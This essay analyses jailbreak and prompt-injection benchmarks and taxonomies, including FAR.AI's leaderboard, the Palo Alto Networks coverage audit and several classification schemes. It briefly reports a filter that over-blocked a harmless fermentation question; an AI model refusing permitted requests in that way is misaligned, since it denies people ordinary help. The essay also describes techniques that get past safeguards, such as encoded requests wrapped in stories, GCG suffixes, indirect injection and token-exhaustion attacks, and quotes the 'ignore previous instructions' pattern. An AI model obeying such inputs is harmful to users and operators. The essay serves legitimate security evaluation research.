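Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security. This is fair, though his response doesn't dispute the failures. F5, which sells security products, provides some outside support for the order of the models. Its *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports that Fable 5 entered F5's own security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. FAR.AI isn't entirely detached from the industry, since it also tests models before release (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*).

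A more serious problem is that the test contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would tie for first place. Anthropic's filters blocked every plain harmful request to Fable 5, which is impressive, but the test can't show what else they block. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it classified the question as biology and switched him to an older model. One anecdote doesn't establish the false positive rate, but the standard needs that rate to support its claim that the other developers could close the gap with ordinary engineering.

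### What a jailbreak costs

The $58 for Grok is the money FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. An attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tries attacks one at a time, screens each on 8 requests, confirms the promising ones on 103 and stops at the first success. Roughly,

expected cost = price per prompt × prompts per attack × attacks tried

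Suppose each prompt costs 2 cents, screening an attack takes 8 prompts, and the one attack in ten that passes needs 95 more. Testing an attack then takes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 prompts. If one attack in twenty is confirmed, the expected cost per confirmed attack is $0.02 × 17.5 × 20 = $7. Timm and colleagues raise this estimate if the successful attacks are similar, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer chances than ten different ideas.

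Excluding biology, this method gives costs of $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. It changes the order of the domains but not of the models. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, but in the model of a single attacker it is the most expensive of the four, at $206. The post also claims that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. This doesn't match the paper, where an attack needs to be universal in only one domain and none was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

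For the two models it did not break, FAR.AI gives a minimum cost of about $14,200. This figure depends on how many attacks were tried, so it is not an estimate of what breaking Fable 5 would cost. It comes from the same reasoning as the 0.3% limit above, and Timm and colleagues give the same figure wherever they found no successful attack, including for Grok in biology. Twice as many failed attacks would have roughly doubled the minimum without any change in the models. The minimum also applies only to random search with FAR.AI's tools. The Cognitive Revolution notes suggest that a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks.

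All these figures cover only the charges for using the model, not the work of building the tools or replacing banned accounts, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies instead uses the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. For some models, this rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though testers eventually broke every system. This measure includes the expert's labour, but the result depends on which expert does the testing.

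Neither measure covers what the attacker gains. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* describes a draft system for rating cyber jailbreaks, developed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The system scores how easy a jailbreak is to find and use, but gives most weight to whether it lets the attacker do something that other available tools don't. FAR.AI's judge checks whether a reply is specific and relevant, but not whether it's correct. Findings are mixed on whether jailbreaks make answers worse. Gleave cites one study in which accuracy fell by up to 92%, and a newer one in which the latest models lost almost no accuracy.

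FAR.AI argues that the weakest model matters because an attacker refused by one model will try another. By that reasoning, version 1.0 leaves out an important part of the market, because it covers no open-weight models. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Every attack in the test is static. The funnel uses the model's replies to choose among attacks, but never to change one. An adaptive attacker revises a failed prompt and tries again, or has a program do so thousands of times. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because they would be too expensive to run across so many attacks and requests.

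They also acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. Leaving these methods out therefore matters most for the two models that passed. Their scores of zero are good evidence that a casual attacker using well-known techniques will struggle, but weak evidence that a patient attacker will.

A developer can prepare for a fixed list before releasing a model, whereas an adaptive attacker gets to study the finished defence. Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences they examined, including many that had looked strong in their original tests. There is some newer evidence in the same direction from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports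 its finding that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. (Attackers can also adapt within a single conversation, which FAR.AI's fixed follow-ups don't test.)

A pass also applies only to the version tested, so GPT-5.6 Sol's result in July does not guarantee that its successors would pass. OpenAI adjusted what its GPT-6.2 models refuse after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse, according to company documentation quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

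### Training against the list

Publishing a list of techniques gives developers an obvious way to improve their scores, and FAR.AI wants them to use it. Timm and colleagues suggest that the same tools could generate millions of prompts for developing safeguards. The list serves its purpose if this teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests however they are presented.

But the model might learn only to recognise the listed techniques, just as ChatGPT's safeguards seem to have recognised the wording of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected. FAR.AI's test is harder to memorise than a fixed set of prompts, because the 67 techniques can be combined in many ways. A developer could still train a model to spot them, and the model might then refuse harmless role play while failing to spot a technique that isn't on the list.

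How well an improvement works against attacks that aren't on the list depends largely on which defence the developer improves. A filter that checks replies for dangerous content should help because it doesn't have to recognise the technique, provided it can read encoded replies. The leaderboard records only whether the model produced harmful content, so outsiders can't tell which kind of defence led to a good result. F5's ranking has the same limitation. Grok 4.7 is in third place in a later edition, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which could be because xAI made its models more robust in general or because it trained them on known attacks.

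MLCommons chose secrecy as one solution, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also keeps its test items private. FAR.AI compromised by describing the types of technique publicly, giving the unredacted report to developers and selected researchers, and holding some attacks back from the test. If a new model later resists the listed techniques but fails against withheld ones that used to be equally hard to resist, its developer has probably trained it on the list.

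## The Palo Alto Networks audit: what published benchmarks leave untested

MLCommons and FAR.AI each chose the attacks for their own test. A company that reads the results of several benchmarks also needs to know which attacks none of them includes. In May 2026, four researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, tried to find out. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorted the attacks described in 932 papers and checked which kinds appear in six public benchmarks. (The company already had a taxonomy of prompt attacks, which it announced in Palo Alto Networks' *New Frontier of GenAI Threats* (2025).)

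The Palo Alto Networks audit reports that the three main benchmarks cover at most 25% of the possible combinations of target and technique, and that none of the six benchmarks includes attacks meant to make a service slow, expensive or useless.

### From 932 papers to 507 leaves

The papers are English-language preprints from 2023 to April 2026. They all come from a database of language-model vulnerabilities kept by Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools. The team processed them in four steps.

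1. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and listed every specific, named attack on a model in use. For each one it wrote a description and an example, and noted whether the paper had introduced the attack or cited it from elsewhere. Its instructions told it to skip defences, evaluation metrics, umbrella terms and attacks on training. This produced 6,366 mentions in 863 papers, and the other 69 papers contained no suitable attack.
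2. A program standardised the names and merged different names for the same attack, using more than 50 clusters of variants that the team had compiled by hand. This left 2,521 attack groups.
3. The program then looked for a leaf of the taxonomy with the same name (2.1% of groups) or a very similar one (2.7%). Gemini classified the remaining 95.2% by comparing each attack's description with a catalogue of the leaves.
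4. The team reviewed the 161 groups that fitted no leaf and dropped them, mostly because they weren't attacks or were out of scope.

The language model did the reading and sorting, but the researchers designed the tree. Of its 507 leaves, 430 are types of attack, in five categories: jailbreaking (316), prompt injection (47), information disclosure (35), service disruption (26) and manipulation of how a model generates text (6). The other 77 are methods for finding attacks.

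Only 401 of the 507 leaves contain an attack from the papers. The team wrote the other 106, such as an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation, from the wider security literature and its own reasoning about threats. These additions are useful in a checklist because attackers can use methods that no paper has described, but they make the total a poor measure of what researchers have studied.

The separate category for methods addresses a problem in *Attack Atlas*, which defines its specialized tokens partly by how they were produced. Iyer and colleagues use GCG as their example, filing the program under attack generation and tracking the string it computes as a separate attack. A paper about a faster search and a paper about the strings' effect on a model can therefore go in different categories. The separation isn't perfect, since the catalogue that Gemini used lists "universal adversarial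 suffix", a name for the string, as another name for GCG.

### Twenty-nine names for one attack

GCG appears under 29 names in 376 of the papers. AutoDAN, another automated method, appears under 11 names in 259 papers. In 2023, Schulhoff and colleagues complained about inconsistent names, and the problem evidently persisted.

Some of the 29 are probably trivial, such as an abbreviation and its full form. Even so, a literature search for one name misses results published under another. Different names can also make an old technique look new. The team found 33 cases in which Gemini had wrongly recorded an attack as a paper's own invention. Most were generic labels or duplicates from the same paper, but five were rediscoveries of attacks others had already published.

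The tree also has leaves that are too broad. Sixty contain at least ten distinct techniques each, and the largest, which covers images altered to mislead a model, contains 126. Because one leaf can cover a single trick or a whole research area, any measure based on counting leaves is rough.

### Four targets and six techniques

For the audit, Iyer and colleagues classified every leaf a second time, in a grid whose rows show the attacker's goal. The rows come from STRIDE, a checklist that software engineers use to identify possible threats to a system.

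The team separated the first two rows, safety bypass and system hijacking, by what the model does when an attack succeeds. The attack is a safety bypass if the model writes something harmful, and hijacking if it takes an action, such as calling a tool or running code. This distinction is practical because a content filter may stop a safety bypass, but access controls are more useful against hijacking.

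The columns show which layer of defence the attack gets around. The team defines each column by an ideal defence that would stop everything in it:

- *Instructional* attacks would fail against a model that always followed the right instructions when instructions conflict.
- *Persuasion* would fail if safety training were immune to social manipulation.
- *Obfuscation* would fail against a model that could decode any form of writing.
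- *Cross-modal* attacks would fail if safeguards worked as well for images and sound as for text.
- *Indirect injection* would fail against a model that could always tell developer, user and outside material apart.
- *Model internals* covers attacks that exploit the model's architecture or internal signals, and would need defences at that level.

Categories like these should help a developer who wants to know what to fix, but the definitions are harder to apply, even in the team's own example. The team puts GCG's strings under safety bypass and obfuscation because they get past input filters. However, GCG adds its string to a request that can remain in plain English, so even perfect decoding would not help a model understand the request better. A filter for improbable text is also one of the standard defences against such strings.

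The table shows the number of leaves in each cell. H, I and A mark the cells that the team credits to HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the three main benchmarks. An asterisk means partial coverage.

| | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H*) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H*) | 0 | 13 |
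| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Safety bypass accounts for 377 of the 507 leaves, or 74%. Researchers have recently paid more attention to other targets. Between the second half of 2023 and early 2026, the share of attack groups aimed at safety bypass fell from 92% to 74%, while the share aimed at hijacking rose from 5% to 16%.

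### What the three benchmarks contain

*HarmBench* (2024) tests whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests under attack. It combines 18 attack methods with 510 harmful behaviours, and its first release included results for 33 models. As *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) explains, HarmBench classifies the behaviours separately, by topic (such as cybercrime or misinformation) and by kind of task. The audit leaves out this hazard taxonomy and covers only the 18 methods, which all aim at safety bypass.

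The other two benchmarks test agents that read something an attacker has written. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, all written with help from GPT-4, to make 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. Thirty of the attacker instructions would harm the user directly, for example by moving money or unlocking a door. The other 32 are meant to steal data, and count as successful only if the agent finds the data and sends it to the attacker. An agent built on GPT-4 followed the attacker's instructions about 24% of the time, or 47% when the attacker added a fixed sentence telling it to ignore previous instructions.

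Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated workplaces in which an agent handles email, Slack messages, travel bookings or a bank account. Within each one, they paired every user task with every attacker goal:

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 security cases

A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether, for example, the money has moved. This avoids using a language model as judge, which the injected text might also fool. Later versions of AgentDojo have more cases, over 900 in total according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Researchers still use the benchmark widely, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on it.

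Iyer and colleagues say the three benchmarks have "zero overlapping cells". HarmBench shares no cells with the other two, but their table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. They also write at one point that no benchmark covers hijacking or information exfiltration, though the table places both agent benchmarks in those two rows.

### A quarter or four-fifths

The three benchmarks reach six of the 24 cells, which gives the headline figure of 25%. But those cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves (78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0), or about 81%.

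| What is counted | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Cells, leaving out partial coverage | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Leaves in the covered cells | 409 of 507 | 81% |
| Targets (rows) with some coverage | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Techniques (columns) with some coverage | 5 of 6 | 83% |

Counting cells treats every cell as equally important, so the single leaf under service disruption and obfuscation has the same weight as the 125 leaves under safety bypass and obfuscation. The result also depends on how finely the grid is divided. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that merging columns would never fill the service disruption row. That is a good defence of the finding about service disruption, but not of the 25% figure.

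Counting leaves assumes that every leaf matters equally. Iyer and colleagues also report this figure, at about 80%, but object that it confuses research attention with danger. Jailbreaking has hundreds of leaves because hundreds of people study it, and their work doesn't protect a company from a runaway bill. The objection is fair, but counting cells doesn't measure danger either. A company whose chatbot has no tools can ignore much of the hijacking row, while a bank that runs an agent may care about that row more than the other three. Weighting the cells by risk would require data on how often each attack happens and how much harm it does, which the audit doesn't have.

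The 81% also treats a leaf as tested whenever a benchmark tests *anything* in the same cell. HarmBench gets credit for 364 leaves, but the team matched each of its 18 methods to one leaf, so it can have reached at most 18 of them, or about 5%. (One method is a collection of human-written jailbreaks, which might reach several leaves if somebody sorted the prompts individually.)

The count of cells has the same weakness. A benchmark gets full credit for a cell if it has five methods or a dedicated set of tests for it. HarmBench gets full credit for obfuscation through automated methods that mostly produce computed strings, although the column also includes codes and ciphers. StrongREJECT, one of three further benchmarks in the audit, tests translation into languages that models have seen less often, but this adds nothing to the coverage figure because HarmBench has already filled that cell.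 The encoding attacks in the MLCommons benchmark would presumably add nothing either. The audit can find combinations that nobody tests, but it can't show whether the tests in a covered cell are good.

Empty cells are also hard to interpret. The cell for information exfiltration by indirect injection contains no leaves, and Iyer and colleagues describe such attacks as absent from the literature. Yet they also say that two published benchmarks test them, and InjecAgent has 32 data-stealing instructions. The most likely explanation is that these attacks appear under hijacking in the tree, since the agent must use a tool to send the data.

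### Would somebody else sort the attacks the same way?

Reviewers for the team checked 200 of the classifications that Gemini made by description and judged 92.0% of them correct (95% confidence interval 87.4% to 95.0%). In 12 of the 16 errors, Gemini chose the right category but the wrong leaf.

Two experts also worked separately on 115 attacks, so that the team could measure how well they agreed. Raw agreement can be misleading here. Suppose two people sort prompts into "jailbreak" and "other" without reading them, and each chooses "jailbreak" 90% of the time. Both will choose "jailbreak" for 81% of the prompts (0.9 × 0.9) and "other" for 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

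κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the two people in the example would get 0 despite agreeing on 82% of the prompts.

| | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Same leaf (507 choices) | 70.4% | 0.70 |
| Same cell (24 choices) | 86.1% | 0.84 |

The two figures are nearly identical for leaves because two people choosing at random among 507 leaves would rarely pick the same one. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 1% for leaves and 13% for cells.

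These results are respectable for such a large tree, but they are probably a little too high. The experts reviewed the pipeline's answer and proposed another leaf if they disagreed. Two people who see the same suggestion tend to agree more often than two who start from nothing, and kappa doesn't correct for that. One expert was also stricter than the other, accepting 72% of the pipeline's answers rather than 92%. In 29 of their 34 disagreements about leaves, one expert accepted the pipeline's answer and the other wanted a more specific leaf nearby. The accuracy of 92.0% therefore depends a good deal on how exact a classification has to be.

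As a further check, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same instructions and the same 200 attacks. Its labels matched Gemini's on the row 94.5% of the time, on the cell 80.5% and on the leaf 63.0%. The two models disagreed most often about whether an attack was obfuscation or persuasion, and next most often about whether it was obfuscation or instructional. These disagreements matter because the grid's columns are supposed to identify the defence that failed. When the labels differ, a developer has little guidance on whether to improve the decoding of unusual text or make safety training harder to manipulate.

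The human experts disagreed most often about where in the grid to place information disclosure attacks (6 of 15) and service disruption attacks (4 of 15), so the counts in the lower rows are less reliable than those at the top.

None of these checks covers the step that produced the coverage figure, which was placing the benchmarks in the grid. The team did this by reading the benchmarks' documentation, and correctly points out that errors in sorting the papers can't affect it. But the team reports no test of whether a second person would place the benchmarks in the same cells. Its counts of HarmBench's methods in the four columns also add up to 20 instead of 18.

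### One database

Promptfoo doesn't publish its rules for including papers. To see how representative the database is, Iyer and colleagues searched it for the papers cited in an independent survey of attacks on agents. The database contained 8 of the 26 papers that were in scope. All the techniques from the other 18 were still in the taxonomy because other papers had cited them, so the list of attacks may be fairly complete even though the sample of papers isn't.

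The extraction step also misses some attacks. When an expert checked 13 of the papers, Gemini had found 76 of 85 attacks. The nine it missed were all lesser known.

Iyer and colleagues are wrong to argue that any bias in the database would strengthen their case. They say that if the database favours popular subjects, the neglected ones must be even more neglected than the counts suggest. But if it contains too many jailbreaking papers, other subjects make up a *larger* share of the real literature than of the sample. The claims about what researchers neglect depend on this argument, but the finding about benchmarks doesn't.

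### The missing tests for service disruption

Service disruption covers attacks that waste a model's computing time, raise its owner's bill or make its answers worse. Iyer and colleagues cite OverThink, which made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. Another attack, ThinkTrap, cut a service to 1% of its normal capacity with five requests a minute. A judge that looks for harmful content would flag neither attack. To detect such attacks, a benchmark has to record token counts, response times and costs as well as the text of the reply.

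The claim that no audited benchmark tests this needs a qualification, because AgentDojo records how often an agent still completes the user's task when the attacker's text is present. Debenedetti and colleagues write that this can be read as robustness to denial-of-service attacks, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version maintained by the UK government, describes the measure the same way. It reports that GPT-4o solved 69% of the tasks normally and 50% under attack. The attackers in AgentDojo want to hijack the agent, so the lost work is a side effect, but worse performance is one of the three kinds of disruption in the audit's own taxonomy. If AgentDojo received partial credit for it, the coverage figure would rise to 7 of 24 cells, or 29%.

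A more serious omission is *BenchOverflow*, published in January 2026, four months before the audit. It's a benchmark of ordinary-looking prompts that make a model write far too much, such as requests for enormous lists. It has nine types of attack with more than 300 prompts each, and its first test covered nine models. Adding a reminder to be concise reduced the excess in all of them. Iyer and colleagues cite *BenchOverflow* as evidence that such attacks work and use it in their plan for a future benchmark, but it isn't among the six they audited. Their finding that this row is empty is therefore true only of the benchmarks they chose, all of which date from 2023 or 2024.

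The Palo Alto Networks audit recommends starting with service disruption because it has "the highest novelty rate", meaning the share of mentions in which a paper introduces the attack instead of citing it. But the audit's own table gives service disruption a rate of 34.3%, lower than the 39.6% for information disclosure and the 41.5% for manipulation of text generation. The order means little anyway, because each category has only 82 to 134 mentions. A high rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a subject is growing quickly. In a small field whose papers rarely compare their attacks with one another, the rate will be high even if little research is being done. In jailbreaking, hundreds of papers mention GCG, and every mention after the first lowers the rate.

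Later work suggests that the row is still mostly unfilled. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) increased agents' token use by up to 658 times on two general tests of tool use. *Bounded Autonomy* (November 2026) tested a defence against three such attacks on another general agent benchmark. Under the heaviest version of one attack, the defence cut an agent's consumption from about 720,000 tokens to 186,000. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) covers attacks that run up an agent's bill. The first two papers each used their own attacks and settings, so their results can't be compared the way results from a shared benchmark could. Companies may also have private tests. Giskard's *Denial Of Service* describes a probe in a commercial scanner that tries to make an agent use too many resources.

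BenchOverflow thus covers at least the cell for disruption by plain instructions. It may cover a few others, since its nine types include role play and text that is hard for a model to split into tokens. It doesn't test agents whose tools return material that takes a lot of computation to process.

The model internals column includes some attacks that require access to the weights, such as altering a model's internal activity to suppress refusals, although the audit's stated scope excludes them. Iyer and colleagues keep them because attackers use them on a finished model and they are prominent in the literature. A company that rents a model through an API can't run such attacks and has less reason to worry about them. Without the column, the three benchmarks would cover 6 of 20 cells, or 30%.

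Researchers have also tested these attacks on existing benchmarks, and the audit cites one that succeeded on 98% of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and on 95% of those in HarmBench. Testers already have the harmful requests they would need, but the benchmarks' standard attacks don't include this type.

Newer benchmarks may fill other cells. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) tests the models inside agents with ten "threat snapshots", each isolating one step of an agent's work. It appeared seven months before the audit but isn't one of the six audited benchmarks, so the coverage figure doesn't include it.

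## How the taxonomies classify the same prompt

Suppose an attacker takes a request that a model should refuse, writes it in a simple code that replaces each letter with another, and puts the coded text inside a short story for the model to continue. This single message combines two common techniques. The five taxonomies described so far would put it in different categories, and several of their rules leave the correct category unclear.

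### One prompt under five taxonomies

*Attack Atlas* labels such cases "mixed technique", but a tester may also want to record the parts. The story looks like social hacking, probably under "hypothetical", or under role play if the model has to speak as a character. It could also count as nesting, an encoding category for requests folded into another task, since continuing a story is a task. The code best fits token smuggling, though Rawat and colleagues define obfuscation broadly enough to include it and mention ASCII under both headings. So one tester might report social hacking plus encoding, and another might report encoding alone.

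The Sapienza taxonomy is the easiest to apply, because Giarrusso and colleagues record every technique. The prompt gets one label for fiction and one for encoding. However, they label whole conversations. If a student tried the story in one message and the encoding in the next, the conversation would get the same two labels, even though the student never combined the techniques.

Under MLCommons 0.7, the annotator must choose one leaf, and at least three of the eight categories are plausible: encoding tricks, role play and templates, and content framing, which surrounds a request with harmless context. Maple and colleagues tell annotators to go by the dominant mechanism and to leave the prompt out if there isn't one. The choice determines which v1.0 result seems relevant. Role play had a high rate of unsafe replies, encoding tricks had a much lower one, and there is no result for content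 framing.

The dominant mechanism may also depend on the model. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold for coded requests. The code hinders the attack on a model too weak to read it, but may make it work on a stronger one.

Classification also affects how MLCommons builds the test. When an attack produces an invalid prompt, the team replaces it with a prompt made by a different attack from the same category. If the example counted as role play, a role-play prompt with no code could replace it.

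FAR.AI's list requires exactly one core strategy per attack. A letter code is a transformation, so the story must be the core strategy. This classification holds only if the story counts as carrying the request. If the story merely adds context, it is an augmentation, and the attack has no core strategy.

On the Palo Alto grid, the row depends on R. The attack is a safety bypass if R asks for harmful text, and hijacking if R asks an agent to misuse a tool. The column has four possibilities and is harder to determine, because it depends on which ideal defence would stop the attack.

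| What gets R past the safeguards | Would perfect decoding stop it? | Would immunity to manipulation stop it? | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code alone | Yes | No | Obfuscation |
| The story alone | No | Yes | Persuasion |
| Only the two together | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Either one by itself | No | No | Neither |

The prompt is identical in all four rows, so nobody can tell from its text alone which column is right. This may partly explain why the two language models in the Palo Alto audit disagreed most often about obfuscation and persuasion.

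### Six axes

These schemes and several others classify an attack by different facts about it. Changing one detail of the example at a time can separate six of these facts.

*Surface form* is what a reader can see in the text. If the attacker replaces the letter code with Morse code, the form changes, though the attack may work for the same reason. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) classifies techniques by the level of language they use, from spelling and vocabulary to grammar, meaning and use in context. The letter code would presumably count as spelling and the story as context. The paper already treated technique and intended harm as independent, and noted that attacks often combine techniques.

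Classifying an attack by *mechanism* means making a claim about why it works. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* groups attacks by the weakness in training that they exploit, and calls an attack "mixed" if it combines techniques from two or more groups. In the example, the letter code exploits mismatched generalisation. The example is mixed if the story works by setting competing objectives against each other, but not if it works because safety training included too little fiction, since the story would then exploit mismatched generalisation too.

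Damianakis and Psounis instead ask which of the model's decisions the text is meant to change. They propose six, which concern:

- the instruction itself;
- its apparent source;
- whether an inspection would recognise it;
- the reason to comply;
- the situation or role;
- the form of the response.

The example gets two labels because the code affects recognition and the story affects the situation. This taxonomy covers only prompt injection, which needs an instruction to override. If the attacker sends the same text to a model with no system prompt, it's only a jailbreak and falls outside the taxonomy.

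The *defence layer bypassed* can change while the prompt stays the same. If the developer adds a filter that decodes letter codes, an attack that needed both the code and the story stops working. But if the story was enough by itself, the attack still works and is now clearly a case of persuasion.

Replacing the request R while keeping the story and the code isolates the *attacker's goal*. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) propose classifying jailbreaks by the cyberattack they would assist, with 14 classes such as malware and phishing. They applied 912 rewriting strategies to 125 harmful requests, which gave 114,000 prompts. They classified each *plain* request by a vote among six language models and gave all 912 versions the same label, so the story and the code have no effect on it.

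This is a hazard taxonomy by the definitions used here, although Hossain and colleagues call its classes attack categories. It would help a company that worries mainly about phishing, because the researchers also rank the strategies within each class. But a request for hate speech has no obvious place in it. The names can also mislead, since "privilege escalation" is a kind of cyberattack in this taxonomy, but in the Sapienza taxonomy it means telling the model that the user has special access.

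The *method of generation* can differ even if the final text doesn't. A person might write the story by hand, or a language model might revise it until the target model complies. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, sort attack methods into seven types. ("SoK" means systematisation of knowledge, a kind of survey.)

- *Logprob* attacks use signals such as the probabilities a model assigns to words.
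- *Shuffle* attacks make small edits, such as changing the order of words.
- *LLM* attacks have another language model write or refine the prompt.
- *Multi-round* attacks take several turns.
- *Flaw* attacks exploit a weakness of particular models, for instance in handling some languages.
- *Strategy* attacks use manipulation designed by people.
- *Template* attacks vary a set of complete prompts.

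In Xu and colleagues' taxonomy, a handwritten version of the example could be a strategy attack because of its story or a flaw attack because of its code, since they list a cipher attack under flaws. If a language model wrote it, it could be an LLM attack. Like MLCommons, they classify overlapping cases by the dominant mechanism, but this is harder in their taxonomy because not all of its types are mechanisms. "LLM" describes who writes the prompt and "multi-round" describes the number of messages, so an annotator would have to decide whether a prompt's authorship or its content is dominant.

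*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which covers 272 studies in its current version, first separates attacks that use only the public interface from those that use the model's internals, then divides each group by method. The example belongs under prompt modification in the first group, with one label for encoding and another for "intent concealment", which includes narratives. If the attacker used a model's weights to choose the wording, the prompt would also get a label in the second group. A company's input filter would receive the same message either way, but a red team without the weights would need to know whether the attacker had used them.

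Hong and colleagues allow several labels per prompt because a single dominant label would hide combinations. They contrast this with the rule used by Xu and colleagues.

The table compares nine of these schemes. Their sizes are not directly comparable because some sort individual prompts and others sort attack methods or whole conversations.

| Scheme | Main axis | Size | Labels | Main exclusions |
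|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attack Atlas* | Surface form | 5 families, 23 lowest-level categories | One, or "mixed" | Origin of the prompt, type of harm, multi-turn attacks |
| Sapienza (Giarrusso and colleagues) | Mechanism | 7 families, three levels | Several | Type of harm |
| MLCommons 0.7 (Maple and colleagues) | Mechanism | 4 families, 8 categories, 17 leaves | One | Multi-turn attacks, indirect injection, combinations with no dominant mechanism |
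| FAR.AI | Role in the finished attack | 4 groups, 67 techniques | One core strategy plus optional parts | Adaptive attacks |
| Palo Alto Networks | Attacker's goal and defence bypassed | 24 cells, 507 leaves | One cell and one leaf | Attacks on training |
| Damianakis and Psounis | How the text is built to change a decision | 6 classes, divided into techniques | Several | Delivery, goal, search method, jailbreaks with no instruction to override |
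| Hong and colleagues | Access, then method | 7 groups, 22 subcategories | Several | Attacks unrelated to language |
| Xu and colleagues | Dominant mechanism, loosely defined | 7 types | One | Fine-tuning the target, writing the start of its reply |
| Hossain and colleagues | Cyberattack requested | 14 classes | One | Technique, multi-turn attacks |

### The same results with different weak points

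The choice of scheme can change what a company decides to fix. Suppose a tester sends 300 prompts to a model, with these invented results:

- story only: 30 successes in 100 attempts;
- code only: 10 successes in 100 attempts;
- story and code together: 60 successes in 100 attempts.

The tester can group them in four ways.

| How the combined prompts count | Story | Code | Mixed | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
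| As stories | 90 of 200 (45%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | – | Story |
| As code | 30 of 100 (30%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | – | Code |
| As mixed | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | Mixed |
| Under both labels | 90 of 200 (45%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | – | Story |

A developer who sees the first row might train the model to be more careful with fiction, and one who sees the second might buy a filter that decodes text. Both rows are correct summaries of the same 300 replies. The "mixed" row shows that combinations are the largest problem, but with twenty techniques it would no longer show which ones. Counting every label does, provided the tester also reports the combinations. (The successes in the last row add up to 160, because the 60 combined ones appear twice.)

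Real rankings of attack categories can also depend on a single method. Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks on 11 models with the same 100 harmful requests and found that removing one attack method could reverse one category's advantage over another. Moving a method to another category could therefore have the same effect.

### One standard or several

The best argument for a single standard is that it would let people compare results from different tests. Maple and colleagues complain that benchmarks choose attacks and hazards without a shared scheme, so nobody can compare what they cover. SORRY-Bench, SALAD-Bench and JailbreakBench, three public safety benchmarks, each define their own hazards, so a result for one hazard can't be carried over to another benchmark.

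Damianakis and Psounis found no standard set of categories in any of the more than 20 public prompt-injection datasets they surveyed. Some datasets record only whether a prompt is an attack, while others describe the technique in free text. The researchers combined 20 datasets and labelled thousands of the prompts with one taxonomy, which let them compare benchmarks with LLMail-Inject, a competition in which attackers adapted to defences. The competitors favoured mechanisms that the benchmarks tested too little, a pattern that would have been much harder to see with the original labels.

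A standard taxonomy has to choose a main axis, and the people who use taxonomies need different ones. An input filter can use only the text of the prompt. A developer deciding what to repair needs to know which defence failed, while an investigator looking into a phishing campaign cares more about the attacker's goal. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the schemes from NIST, OWASP and MITRE, which catalogues attacks on AI systems, share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. An early standard could also entrench a poor division, since changing it later would break comparisons with old results.

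Maple and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They think researchers can reasonably choose a scope that fits their question, but that a benchmark used for purchasing, release decisions or regulation has to justify what it includes and excludes. That requires a published rule, though different benchmarks can use different rules.

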